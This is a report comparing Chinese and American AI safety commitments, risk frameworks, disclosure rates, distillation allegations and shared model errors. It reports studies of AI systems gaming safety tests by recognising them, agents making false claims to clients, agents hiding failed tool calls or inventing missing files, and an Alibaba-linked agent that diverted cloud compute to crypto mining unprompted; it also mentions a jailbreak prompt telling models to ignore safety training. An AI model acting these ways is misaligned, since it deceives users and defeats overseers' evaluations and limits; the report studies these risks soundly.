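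| Disclosure | A published safety framework, public reports on how the company carries it out, and more detail for trusted bodies such as governments | The company's safety measures, and each model's abilities, limits and potential risks |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |

Red-teaming means attacking one's own model to find out how it could cause harm. Both groups promise to do it, but the Chinese companies don't promise to look for severe threats. For large models, they agreed to focus on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep this promise by checking whether its model gives bad medical advice, without asking it about pathogens.

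Seoul signatories also have to give examples of situations in which a risk would be intolerable, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold. A "baseline" is much vaguer. The Chinese adjective officially translated as "realistic" is closer to "suited to actual needs", and a company could reasonably take a baseline to mean a minimum standard for its products rather than an upper limit on danger. Without thresholds, the drafters had nothing to attach a stopping condition to.

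The two groups are closer on disclosure. Seoul signatories may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The Chinese companies can warn the public of risks through model documentation or service agreements. Neither group explicitly promises to publish the results of safety tests.

The Chinese companies made some promises of their own, including to detect poisoned training data, encrypt business data, and regularly test their infrastructure by trying to break into it. Seoul signatories focus their security promises on protecting unreleased weights, which is less useful to a company that plans to release its weights. The Chinese companies' line on open-source models is therefore a sensible addition, though they did not specify which measures would be appropriate.

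### Singer's case for convergence

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) argued that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese drafters, citing similar specific promises and some identical language. Singer wrote that Chinese institutions often launch a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international effort, because policies last longer in China if they have Chinese roots. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit in November 2023.

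Singer also noticed that the red lines were missing. The government may have wanted AI to boost the economy, and not wanted to seem to overregulate it after cracking down on technology companies during the pandemic. If so, the omission reflects how far Chinese institutions were willing to restrict companies, not how dangerous they thought AI was.

The case for borrowing is strong, but Singer overstated the similarity by saying that both groups promised to red-team for severe threats. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) counted three Chinese signatories soon afterwards. DeepSeek and Alibaba still hadn't signed by November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025).

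In July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) published a revised Chinese text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The revised text added promises to cooperate internationally and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations, but it did not add thresholds. It also dropped the 2024 text's promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which was the closest that text came to addressing loss of control.

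### The dispute over follow-through

By October 2025 Singer was more sceptical. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) said that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. It also noted that DeepSeek and others were absent from the July 2025 round of Chinese commitments.

A reader commented under the article that it was "highly misleading" because the July document was only a follow-up work plan, so naturally companies had not signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

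The reply is partly right. CnAISDA launched the July document in the name of its own members, so DeepSeek's absence means little, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) even lists DeepSeek as a signatory. But the document is more than a work plan, because it consists of seven numbered commitments. The reply also does not answer the criticism about Seoul.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) reports that 22 companies had signed the alliance's commitments by January 2026, and that 18 companies disclosed 43 practices in July 2025. The practices covered the organisation of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. There were six commitments, and companies disclosed an average of about 2.4 practices each. Unless single practices covered several commitments, a typical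 company reported on fewer than half of them.

The academy recommends future testing, partly to check that companies' disclosures are true and that the measures they describe work in practice. The disclosures are therefore evidence that the companies took the commitments seriously enough to report on them, but weaker evidence of what the companies do. Few companies support their disclosures with published results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a count that found published safety test results for only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese developers.

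The academy's request for the disclosures is better evidence about the companies' independence. Concordia AI reported that the academy, which coordinates the Chinese commitments, asked signatories for details by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for evaluation. The academy also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to two American documents, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

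The academy's 2026 report follows a similar pattern. It cites Alibaba as its example of a company that sets its own compliance limits, which cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. It cites OpenAI as its example for criteria on frontier risks.

### The Shanghai framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI supplied the missing thresholds in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) explains and applies the framework.

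The method first breaks each danger into three parts. The deployment environment is where a model runs and what it can reach. The threat source is whoever or whatever would cause the harm, such as a malicious user or the model itself. The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible. An evaluator then works out how the three could combine.

A test score alone doesn't show how risky a model is, because the risk also depends on who can use the model and under what supervision. If anyone can download a model that is good at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, a terrorist could use it to fix a failed attempt to grow a pathogen. The same ability is much less dangerous if only vetted scientists can use it, under supervision. When the AI laboratory applied the method to biological and chemical risks, it said it would need detailed modelling of the threats before it could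 make firmer claims.

A red line marks an outcome that the authors consider intolerable. A yellow line marks a concrete threat scenario that could lead to that outcome, and serves as an early warning. The two lines create three zones, each with its own rule for release:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
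| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough |

The rule for the red zone is close to the Seoul stopping condition that the alliance had left out.

Much of this came from the West. The laboratory cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when it introduces the idea of frontier risk, and it ran some of its tests with Inspect, software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Most of the dangers it lists would also be familiar to an American lab: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share. Google's framework also sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, as an early warning comparable to the yellow line.

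The three-part analysis is only somewhat newer, because Seoul signatories had already agreed to consider a model's abilities and the context of its deployment. The Shanghai paper makes the threat source a separate element and applies the same procedure to every kind of danger. It also follows the "AI-45° Law", a Chinese proposal that safety should improve in step with capability.

The laboratory's most distinctive choice was to test for collusion, in which several AI agents work together, for example to defraud people on a social network. The Anthropic, Google and Meta frameworks that the Future of Life Institute describes have no separate category for collusion. The laboratory did not assign it to a zone, because the risk depends on more than a single model's ability. Still, such a Chinese test could reveal a danger that American labs overlook.

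Similar names are weaker evidence of borrowing. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) came out five months before the Shanghai laboratory's framework and has almost the same title. It proposes a system that combines AI companies' practices with risk management from other industries. The Shanghai laboratory doesn't cite it in its introduction. The two groups may have chosen their titles independently, since all the words were already in common use.

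Two organizations wrote the Shanghai framework. Neither is a commercial frontier lab, and neither can stop DeepSeek or Alibaba from releasing a model. The framework shows that researchers in China can design a system of thresholds and are willing to publish it, but it doesn't show that any company follows one.

### Whether Chinese companies have their own frameworks

The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba in its July 2026 index, which used evidence up to 3 June. None of them appears to have published one since. The index does not cover Moonshot or MiniMax. Any of these five companies could have an unpublished internal policy.

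The institute's November 2025 table listed Z.ai as having published a framework that it was still implementing, but the 2026 index reports that Z.ai has none and recommends that it publish one. The later finding is more credible because it rests on a fuller review and agrees with what Elmgren and colleagues wrote about the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments. Z.ai was an original signatory, so its framework was due by February 2025. The French company Mistral also signed and has no framework, so this failure is not unique to China.

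American companies have also moved away from the part of the Seoul commitments that the Chinese alliance left out. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Some made a pause depend on what competitors do. They still publish thresholds, which the three Chinese companies do not, but the gap between the two countries' commitments to stop has narrowed. Competition is the likely reason, since nothing suggests that the American companies were following a Chinese document.

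### From similar wording to similar mistakes

Shared wording is good evidence of a common source, but labs that start from the same text can still apply it differently. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all signed the Seoul commitments, and all have since put numbers on the harm they want to prevent:

| Company | Harm that its framework covers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
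| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Anthropic, in its compliance framework | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage |

A cyberattack on a power grid that caused 500 deaths, few other injuries and $2 billion in damage would meet the severity thresholds of xAI and Anthropic but not OpenAI's. Anthropic's figures closely match the definition in a California law, which suggests that a lab's threshold can come from a source other than its own view of the danger. If three companies in the same state can differ this much, a Chinese company that adopted the same clause could differ at least as much.

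Ideas can also change as people copy them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology describes the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as having four levels of risk and allowing deployment only at medium or below. The Future of Life Institute describes the same version as having two thresholds, High and Critical, each with its own safeguards. A Chinese company that relied on the academy's summary could adopt a different rule from OpenAI's while believing it had followed OpenAI.

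A shared source probably matters most when labs decide which dangers to look for. If an American and a Chinese lab take their lists of dangers from the same few documents, both are likely to miss a danger those documents omit. Whether they make the same mistakes about a listed danger depends more on their models, their tests and how their staff interpret the results.

It isn't clear that DeepSeek and Alibaba even share Western labs' list of risks. Their public commitments mention misuse in high-risk situations but don't name biological weapons or loss of control, and neither company has published a threshold. When one of them releases a model, an outsider can't tell from these documents whether the company looked for those dangers and found little, found something and accepted the risk, or never looked.

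## Shared methods, copied outputs and shared model failures

Labs judge a model's risk mostly by watching what it does in tests. If an American and a Chinese model have the same fault and neither lab's tests catch it, both labs will call their model safe, however different their safety policies are. For example, if both models tend to report success when a task has failed, neither lab will notice unless somebody compares the reports with what the models actually did.

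There is now a lot of evidence that models from different developers make the same mistakes, but much less on whether this leads the people who test them to reach the same wrong conclusions.

### Training methods

Labs in both countries train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. In 2017 OpenAI published an algorithm for this called proximal policy optimisation. It uses a second network to predict how well the model will score, and reinforces attempts that beat the prediction. In 2024 DeepSeek published a simpler version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and training compares the reward for each answer with the rewards for the others:

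advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

If two of four answers are correct and get a reward of 1 and the other two get 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. The correct answers therefore get an advantage of +1 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get −1 and become less likely. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, the model that made the company famous. Western developers, including Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, then adopted GRPO.

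Moonshot's Kimi K2 also depended on a foreign idea, the training algorithm Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators released in 2024 after testing it on small models. Moonshot trained K2 with a version it had adapted to much larger models, and it published the changes.

Two labs can use the same training algorithm without their models having the same faults. GRPO makes high-scoring answers more likely, however the answers are scored, so labs that score answers differently will get different models. But if both labs score confident answers above honest admissions of failure, both models will learn to answer confidently even when they have failed.

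Some Western companies also build directly on Chinese models. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, 39 per cent of the adapted models that developers posted on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were based on Qwen. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, among the American companies using Chinese open-weight models. None of the three is a frontier lab, so this reveals little about how OpenAI or Anthropic judges risk. But a fault in Qwen could now appear in many Western products.

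### The distillation allegations

Distillation could transfer more than a published method does, because a model's outputs reflect its habits and mistakes. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the lab was after |
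|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use and the coordination of agents |

Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

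OpenAI made a similar accusation to the US House Select Committee on China. According to Just Security, a law and national security website, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published a joint report on Chinese models. Their chairmen wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to copy American models' abilities. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on such copying.

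DeepSeek had denied an earlier accusation of this kind. Its researchers told referees, in exchanges that *Nature* published with the R1 paper in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that R1's base model could have been trained on AI-written text from the web.

Large-scale copying probably took place, since Anthropic and OpenAI both reported it and Anthropic gave fairly specific evidence. It is much less clear how much the copying contributed to the Chinese models, because a count of exchanges doesn't show how much of the text a lab used in training or what the model gained from it. Anthropic also competes with these labs and used the allegations to argue for export controls on chips. It accepts that distillation is common and legitimate, but objects when competitors break its terms of service and evade its ban on access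 from China to do it.

DeepSeek's exchanges make up less than 1 per cent of those alleged, but they may matter most for independence. Anthropic said DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. In the GRPO formula, those grades would serve as the reward. A model trained this way learns to write answers that Claude grades highly, even where Claude is mistaken.

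Copying can also make models differ. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to write replacements for questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid these subjects. Anthropic also warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, though it presented no tests of this. If Anthropic is right, we could infer something about a copy's dangerous abilities from an American lab's evidence about Claude, but not whether the copy would refuse to use them.

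In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured what larger "student" models learn when trained on the answers of smaller "teachers", using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. They also trained a copy of each student on the correct answers, to find out what it could do without a fallible teacher. When the teacher was wrong but this copy was right, the student still answered correctly 71.9 per cent of the time. When the teacher was right but the copy was wrong, the student was correct 42.2 per cent of the time. So the students picked up some of their teachers' knowledge without most of their mistakes. These were small models learning from even smaller ones, and a model that learns from a much stronger teacher might pick up more of its knowledge and more of its mistakes.

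### How often different models make the same mistake

The largest of these studies is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It took the multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

On Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a public Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

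The paper then tested which features predict agreement. On Helm, the regression estimated that two models whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average would agree about 74 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Coming from the same company added 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added 7 points, sharing a base architecture added 8, and high accuracy in both models added 5. Both results support the paper's claim that more accurate models have more similar errors, but accuracy mattered more than a common developer only on Helm.

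On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Such high agreement on errors may be a useful sign that one model derives from another, or that both derive from a third, but it cannot show which lab copied.

Goel and colleagues used a different measure but found the same trend. They started from error consistency, an existing measure that corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

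k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each 90 per cent accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If the figure is 91 per cent instead, k is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take account of how confident each model is. They then divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its band. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the basic architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

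Later studies, on other kinds of question, mostly agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates and found an average correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. Under the formula for the effective number of opinions, 30 estimates from different models with that correlation are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

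*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) is more encouraging. It gave five models 500 practical calculations and found that the correlation between any two models in which problems they got right ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. It concluded that the models' failures were only partly shared, so combining the models could still help.

The measured size of such effects depends on the comparison used. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models give nearly the same answers to open-ended requests. The original study had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which makes almost any set of answers look alike. With a fairer comparison, much of the similarity disappeared, but some remained. This objection applies less to Kim and colleagues, who compared wrong answers with other wrong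 answers to the same question. Part of the agreement they found may come from the question, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, but two labs that relied on the models would still share their mistakes.

### Comparing Chinese and American models

None of these studies reports the most useful figure, an average correlation for pairs of one Chinese and one American model. A few smaller results suggest that it may be high. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, both open-weight families, to judge factual claims. The Gemma judge and the larger Qwen judge had the most similar errors of any two different models, more similar than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. This was contrary to the paper's expectation that a judge from another family would make different mistakes. The study of numerical estimates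 also found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

Both results come from small models, but they are evidence against assuming that two models must have different blind spots because their developers are in different countries. If lab judgments had the same pattern of errors as these models, they would be about as correlated across the two countries as within each. In the earlier example with eight labs, adding the four Chinese labs would then raise the total from 1.29 opinions to only 1.36.

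Politics is the clearest exception. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news, tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had promoted. The chatbots failed to debunk them 53 per cent of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study: Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026). American models also show some of this influence. In *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. This is probably because they learned Chinese partly from text that had passed the censors.

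### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters more for risk judgments than a wrong answer about law or arithmetic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in actual use. In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety evaluation lab in Singapore, published results for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The lab used an Anthropic test that places a model in a fictional scenario that threatens its goals or continued operation.

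| Model | Rate of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% |

These figures come from The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, which describes the score as the rate at which a model recognised the test and adjusted its answers. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, describes evaluation awareness only as recognition. This difference matters because a model could recognise a test without changing its answers. Chow also reports that the Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near the American level within a few months, as their general abilities improved. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning.

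Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 17 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in 8.3 per cent of them. That rate falls to 4 per cent if it recognises 60 per cent of tests, and to 2 per cent if it recognises 80 per cent. Every lab would underestimate the danger, and the labs with the most capable models would underestimate it most.

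Labs can respond differently when their models recognise that they are being tested. Clement Neo, who co-founded Neo Research, said that Western labs such as Anthropic had invested heavily in research on this kind of risk, while Chinese labs had concentrated on capability. An American lab might therefore discount a good test result that a Chinese lab would accept, even if their models recognise tests equally often.

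The Chinese models also varied in how well they resisted attack. A three-year-old prompt that tells a model to ignore its safety training worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Kimi K2.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max.

### Deception by agents

In September 2026, Reuters published *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), a review of more than 200 documents on agents that run on Chinese models. The article reported at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which such agents deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them. Most were controlled experiments, many of them designed to provoke failures. Reuters found no evidence that an agent running on a Chinese model had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown, but Singer warned that such incidents in China might not become public.

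Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, summarised one case from the investigation that was more than a staged test. An agent called ROME, linked to Alibaba, connected from an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. Security systems detected and blocked it.

Two of the studies compared Chinese and American models directly. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had agents compete for contracts in 50 fictional business scenarios. Each agent knew its own true abilities, costs and limits, while the client saw only what the agents claimed. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the share of sessions with at least one false claim was as follows:

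| Chinese models | Rate | American models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88% | GPT-5 | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 88% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84% | Grok 4 | 86% |

The largest gap in the table is about five of the 50 scenarios, so the two groups look much the same. Baptista and Chen added that deception by the Chinese models rose by 12 to 20 percentage points after the agents had a chance to learn from earlier rounds. These can't all be increases in the rates above, because a rate of 84 per cent or more can't rise by 20 points. They may be increases in the share of an agent's statements that contained a falsehood, which the researchers also measured.

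The other study, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that hide their failures, the fault described at the start of this section. The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks that they couldn't properly complete because, for example, a tool was broken or a file lacked the necessary information. Several of the researchers worked at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two at Alibaba. Averaging the results by country shows the same failures in both groups, but at higher rates among the Chinese models.

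| What the agent did | Six Chinese models | Five American models |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without reporting that it couldn't open the file | 73.8% | 49.0% |
| Answered without reporting that the file lacked the information | 82.5% | 69.0% |
| Used a different file without saying so | 67.5% | 37.0% |
| Didn't report that a download had failed | 81.7% | 60.5% |
| Invented the missing file after the failed download | 30.0% | 13.0% |

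The results for Chinese and Western models overlap a lot. Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B each hid the problem 70 per cent of the time when the file wouldn't open. Meta's Llama was among the worst at reporting failed downloads and the best at not switching files.

Similar rates don't prove that the models fail on the same tasks. Two models that each hide 70 per cent of their failures could both do so on anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent of tasks. Researchers would have to compare the models task by task, as Kim and colleagues did with exam questions, to find out how much their failures overlap.

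Some of the similarity may also come from the software around the models. Guo and colleagues ran all 11 in one framework, and suggested that agents may treat a brief error message as a minor glitch. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) supports that explanation. It found that agents invented a result, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the software clearly signalled the tool's failure. Adding one sentence that described a failure state cut dishonesty to roughly a tenth. Guo and colleagues saw a weaker effect when they told agents not to guess and to report problems. The rate fell from 64 to 25 per cent for a DeepSeek model and from 83 to 50 per cent for Kimi K2. Labs that use the same agent software could therefore see the same fault in quite different models, and could reduce it without retraining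 them.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, told Reuters that the Chinese cases were "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". That seems a fair reading of these experiments. It also means an American lab can learn from a Chinese model's failure, especially one discovered first in China.

### From model errors to human judgments

People who test models don't necessarily pick up the models' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for signs that such mistakes had spread to users of Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 of the site's questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure probably exaggerates how much the models have in common, because the study calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent"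 to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had never shared a source.

Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and checked whether the human forecasts had moved towards the models' answers. They had, but movement towards the true outcome explained the shift, and the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. Metaculus users were also far more accurate than the models and had little reason to defer to them.

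Safety staff at a lab may be just as sceptical. They can read transcripts, consult biologists and try attacks that no model would suggest. But this work is slow, and labs can avoid much of it by having one model grade another. Correlated model errors are most likely to become correlated judgments when labs do this.

A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that leading models, when used as graders, each overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. Goel and colleagues tested nine graders, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and found that all of them also favoured models similar to themselves, even after accounting for the graded models' actual accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's,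 although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

Both Chinese-led studies of deception used American models as graders. Ying and colleagues used GPT-4o to play the client and to identify false claims, though they found that its judgments closely matched those of human annotators. Guo and colleagues wrote their tasks with help from GPT-5 and Gemini, and used GPT-5 to judge all 11 models, including itself. GPT-5 was the only model with a deception rate of zero on the task where the requested file didn't exist. The researchers credited OpenAI's training against deception, which is plausible. GPT-5's bias towards its own answers could also explain the result, although the judge only had to answer simple questions, such as whether the agent had mentioned the missing file.

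If an American lab and a Chinese lab both used GPT-5 to check agents for dishonesty, they would both miss whatever GPT-5 fails to recognise as dishonest. Having different staff, policies and regulators wouldn't prevent this unless somebody also checked a sample by hand. A shared set of test questions has the same drawback, but borrowing one can still be useful. Neo Research used Anthropic's test and found a weakness in Chinese models that their developers' own tests might have missed.

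## What Chinese labs test and publish about their own models

Outsiders can only compare a Chinese lab's view of its models with an American lab's if the Chinese lab has tested them and published what it found. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, checked how often this happens. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent, Baidu, StepFun and ByteDance, which is best known for TikTok. China Economic Review, citing Reuters, gave the results in October 2026:

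| Releases | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With a published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| With such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With no safety disclosure that SemiAnalysis could find | 813 | 94.9% |

The other 13 releases presumably came with some statement about safety but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. Of the 31 published results, 22 appeared after launch. If those models had open weights, people could have downloaded them before the results appeared.

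The count gives every release the same weight. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, 857 in total, so many must be minor versions. A company that tested its main model thoroughly and then released ten smaller versions without separate results would score 9 per cent. The count also goes back to 2021, before safety reports were common anywhere.

Only 31 of the 857 models have published results. The companies may have tested others privately, so the number tested could be anywhere from 31 to all 857.

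The reported figures cover no Western companies, so there is no equivalent Western percentage to compare with the 3.6 per cent. American labs also release many minor versions, and a count that included them all would probably find gaps. The closest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which examined one leading model from each of nine companies. All five American companies had published some results on dangerous capabilities, presented as tests of risk. The three Chinese companies and Mistral had not. This sample is much smaller, but it compares models of similar importance.

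### What American labs publish

The Future of Life Institute recorded what each company had published by 3 June 2026. The table covers models that are no longer the newest, but it shows what a published risk judgment contains.

| Danger | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Needs strong safeguards, but is below the threshold for novel weapons | High, below Critical | No published results |
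| Cyberattacks | Roughly as capable as Opus 4.6 | High, below Critical | One GLM-5 score, reported as a capability |
| Automated AI research | Below the threshold | Below High | No published results |
| Scheming and misalignment | Very low risk, but higher than for earlier models | No evidence that it could escape or sabotage research inside OpenAI | No published results |

To make such a judgment, a lab needs something to compare a score with. One of OpenAI's biological tests has three troubleshooting questions for each of 52 laboratory procedures that experts wrote down. Twelve scientists with PhDs also took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4 per cent. OpenAI can therefore tell whether a model is better than most specialists at troubleshooting a failed experiment. It then considers this result alongside others when deciding which level of its framework the model has reached.

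A lab also has to find out what the model can do when it isn't refusing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all reported testing versions of their models with some or all of the safety training removed. Such tests are even more important for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safety training. Yet the institute found no description of such methods from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

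The American reports have gaps as well. xAI published scores for Grok 4.1 but didn't assign the model a risk level. None of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of how much its current leading model helps people cause harm, though Anthropic had run two on the previous Claude model. The institute also found no company that had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations. OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5.5 widely internally before outside testers finished evaluating it.

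### DeepSeek

DeepSeek published its best-known safety evaluation with the R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. It tested R1 and several rivals on six public safety benchmarks and 1,120 questions of its own. Some of the tests followed a red-teaming framework from Anthropic, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful speech.

DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate and comparable to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. R1 did better with the filtering system DeepSeek uses on its own service. Without it, R1 was relatively unsafe on DeepSeek's own questions. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, made every model tested more likely to answer harmfully, and open models such as R1 and Qwen2.5 were the most vulnerable.

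DeepSeek reported these findings candidly, and the unfiltered result matters most because people who download R1 don't get DeepSeek's filter. But the findings add less to an American lab's judgment than they seem to. DeepSeek took part of its method from Anthropic and compared R1 with an OpenAI model. Being about as safe as GPT-4o is reassuring only if OpenAI was right to judge GPT-4o safe enough. The tests also mainly measured whether R1 would say harmful things. That overlaps with frontier risk, since some harmful requests concern weapons or hacking, but it doesn't measure how much R1 would help an attacker who got past its refusals.

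*Nature*'s peer review may be part of the reason for the evaluation. According to the journal's news report on the paper, DeepSeek clarified details about R1's safety in response to referees' comments. Its next releases didn't go through peer review, and it again published little about safety. In December 2025 it released V3.2, an open-weight model that it said was only slightly behind the best American ones. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the model's documentation didn't mention any safety testing before release, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have tested V3.2 without publishing the results. The institute's entries for V4, which came out in 2026, don't list any safety testing either.

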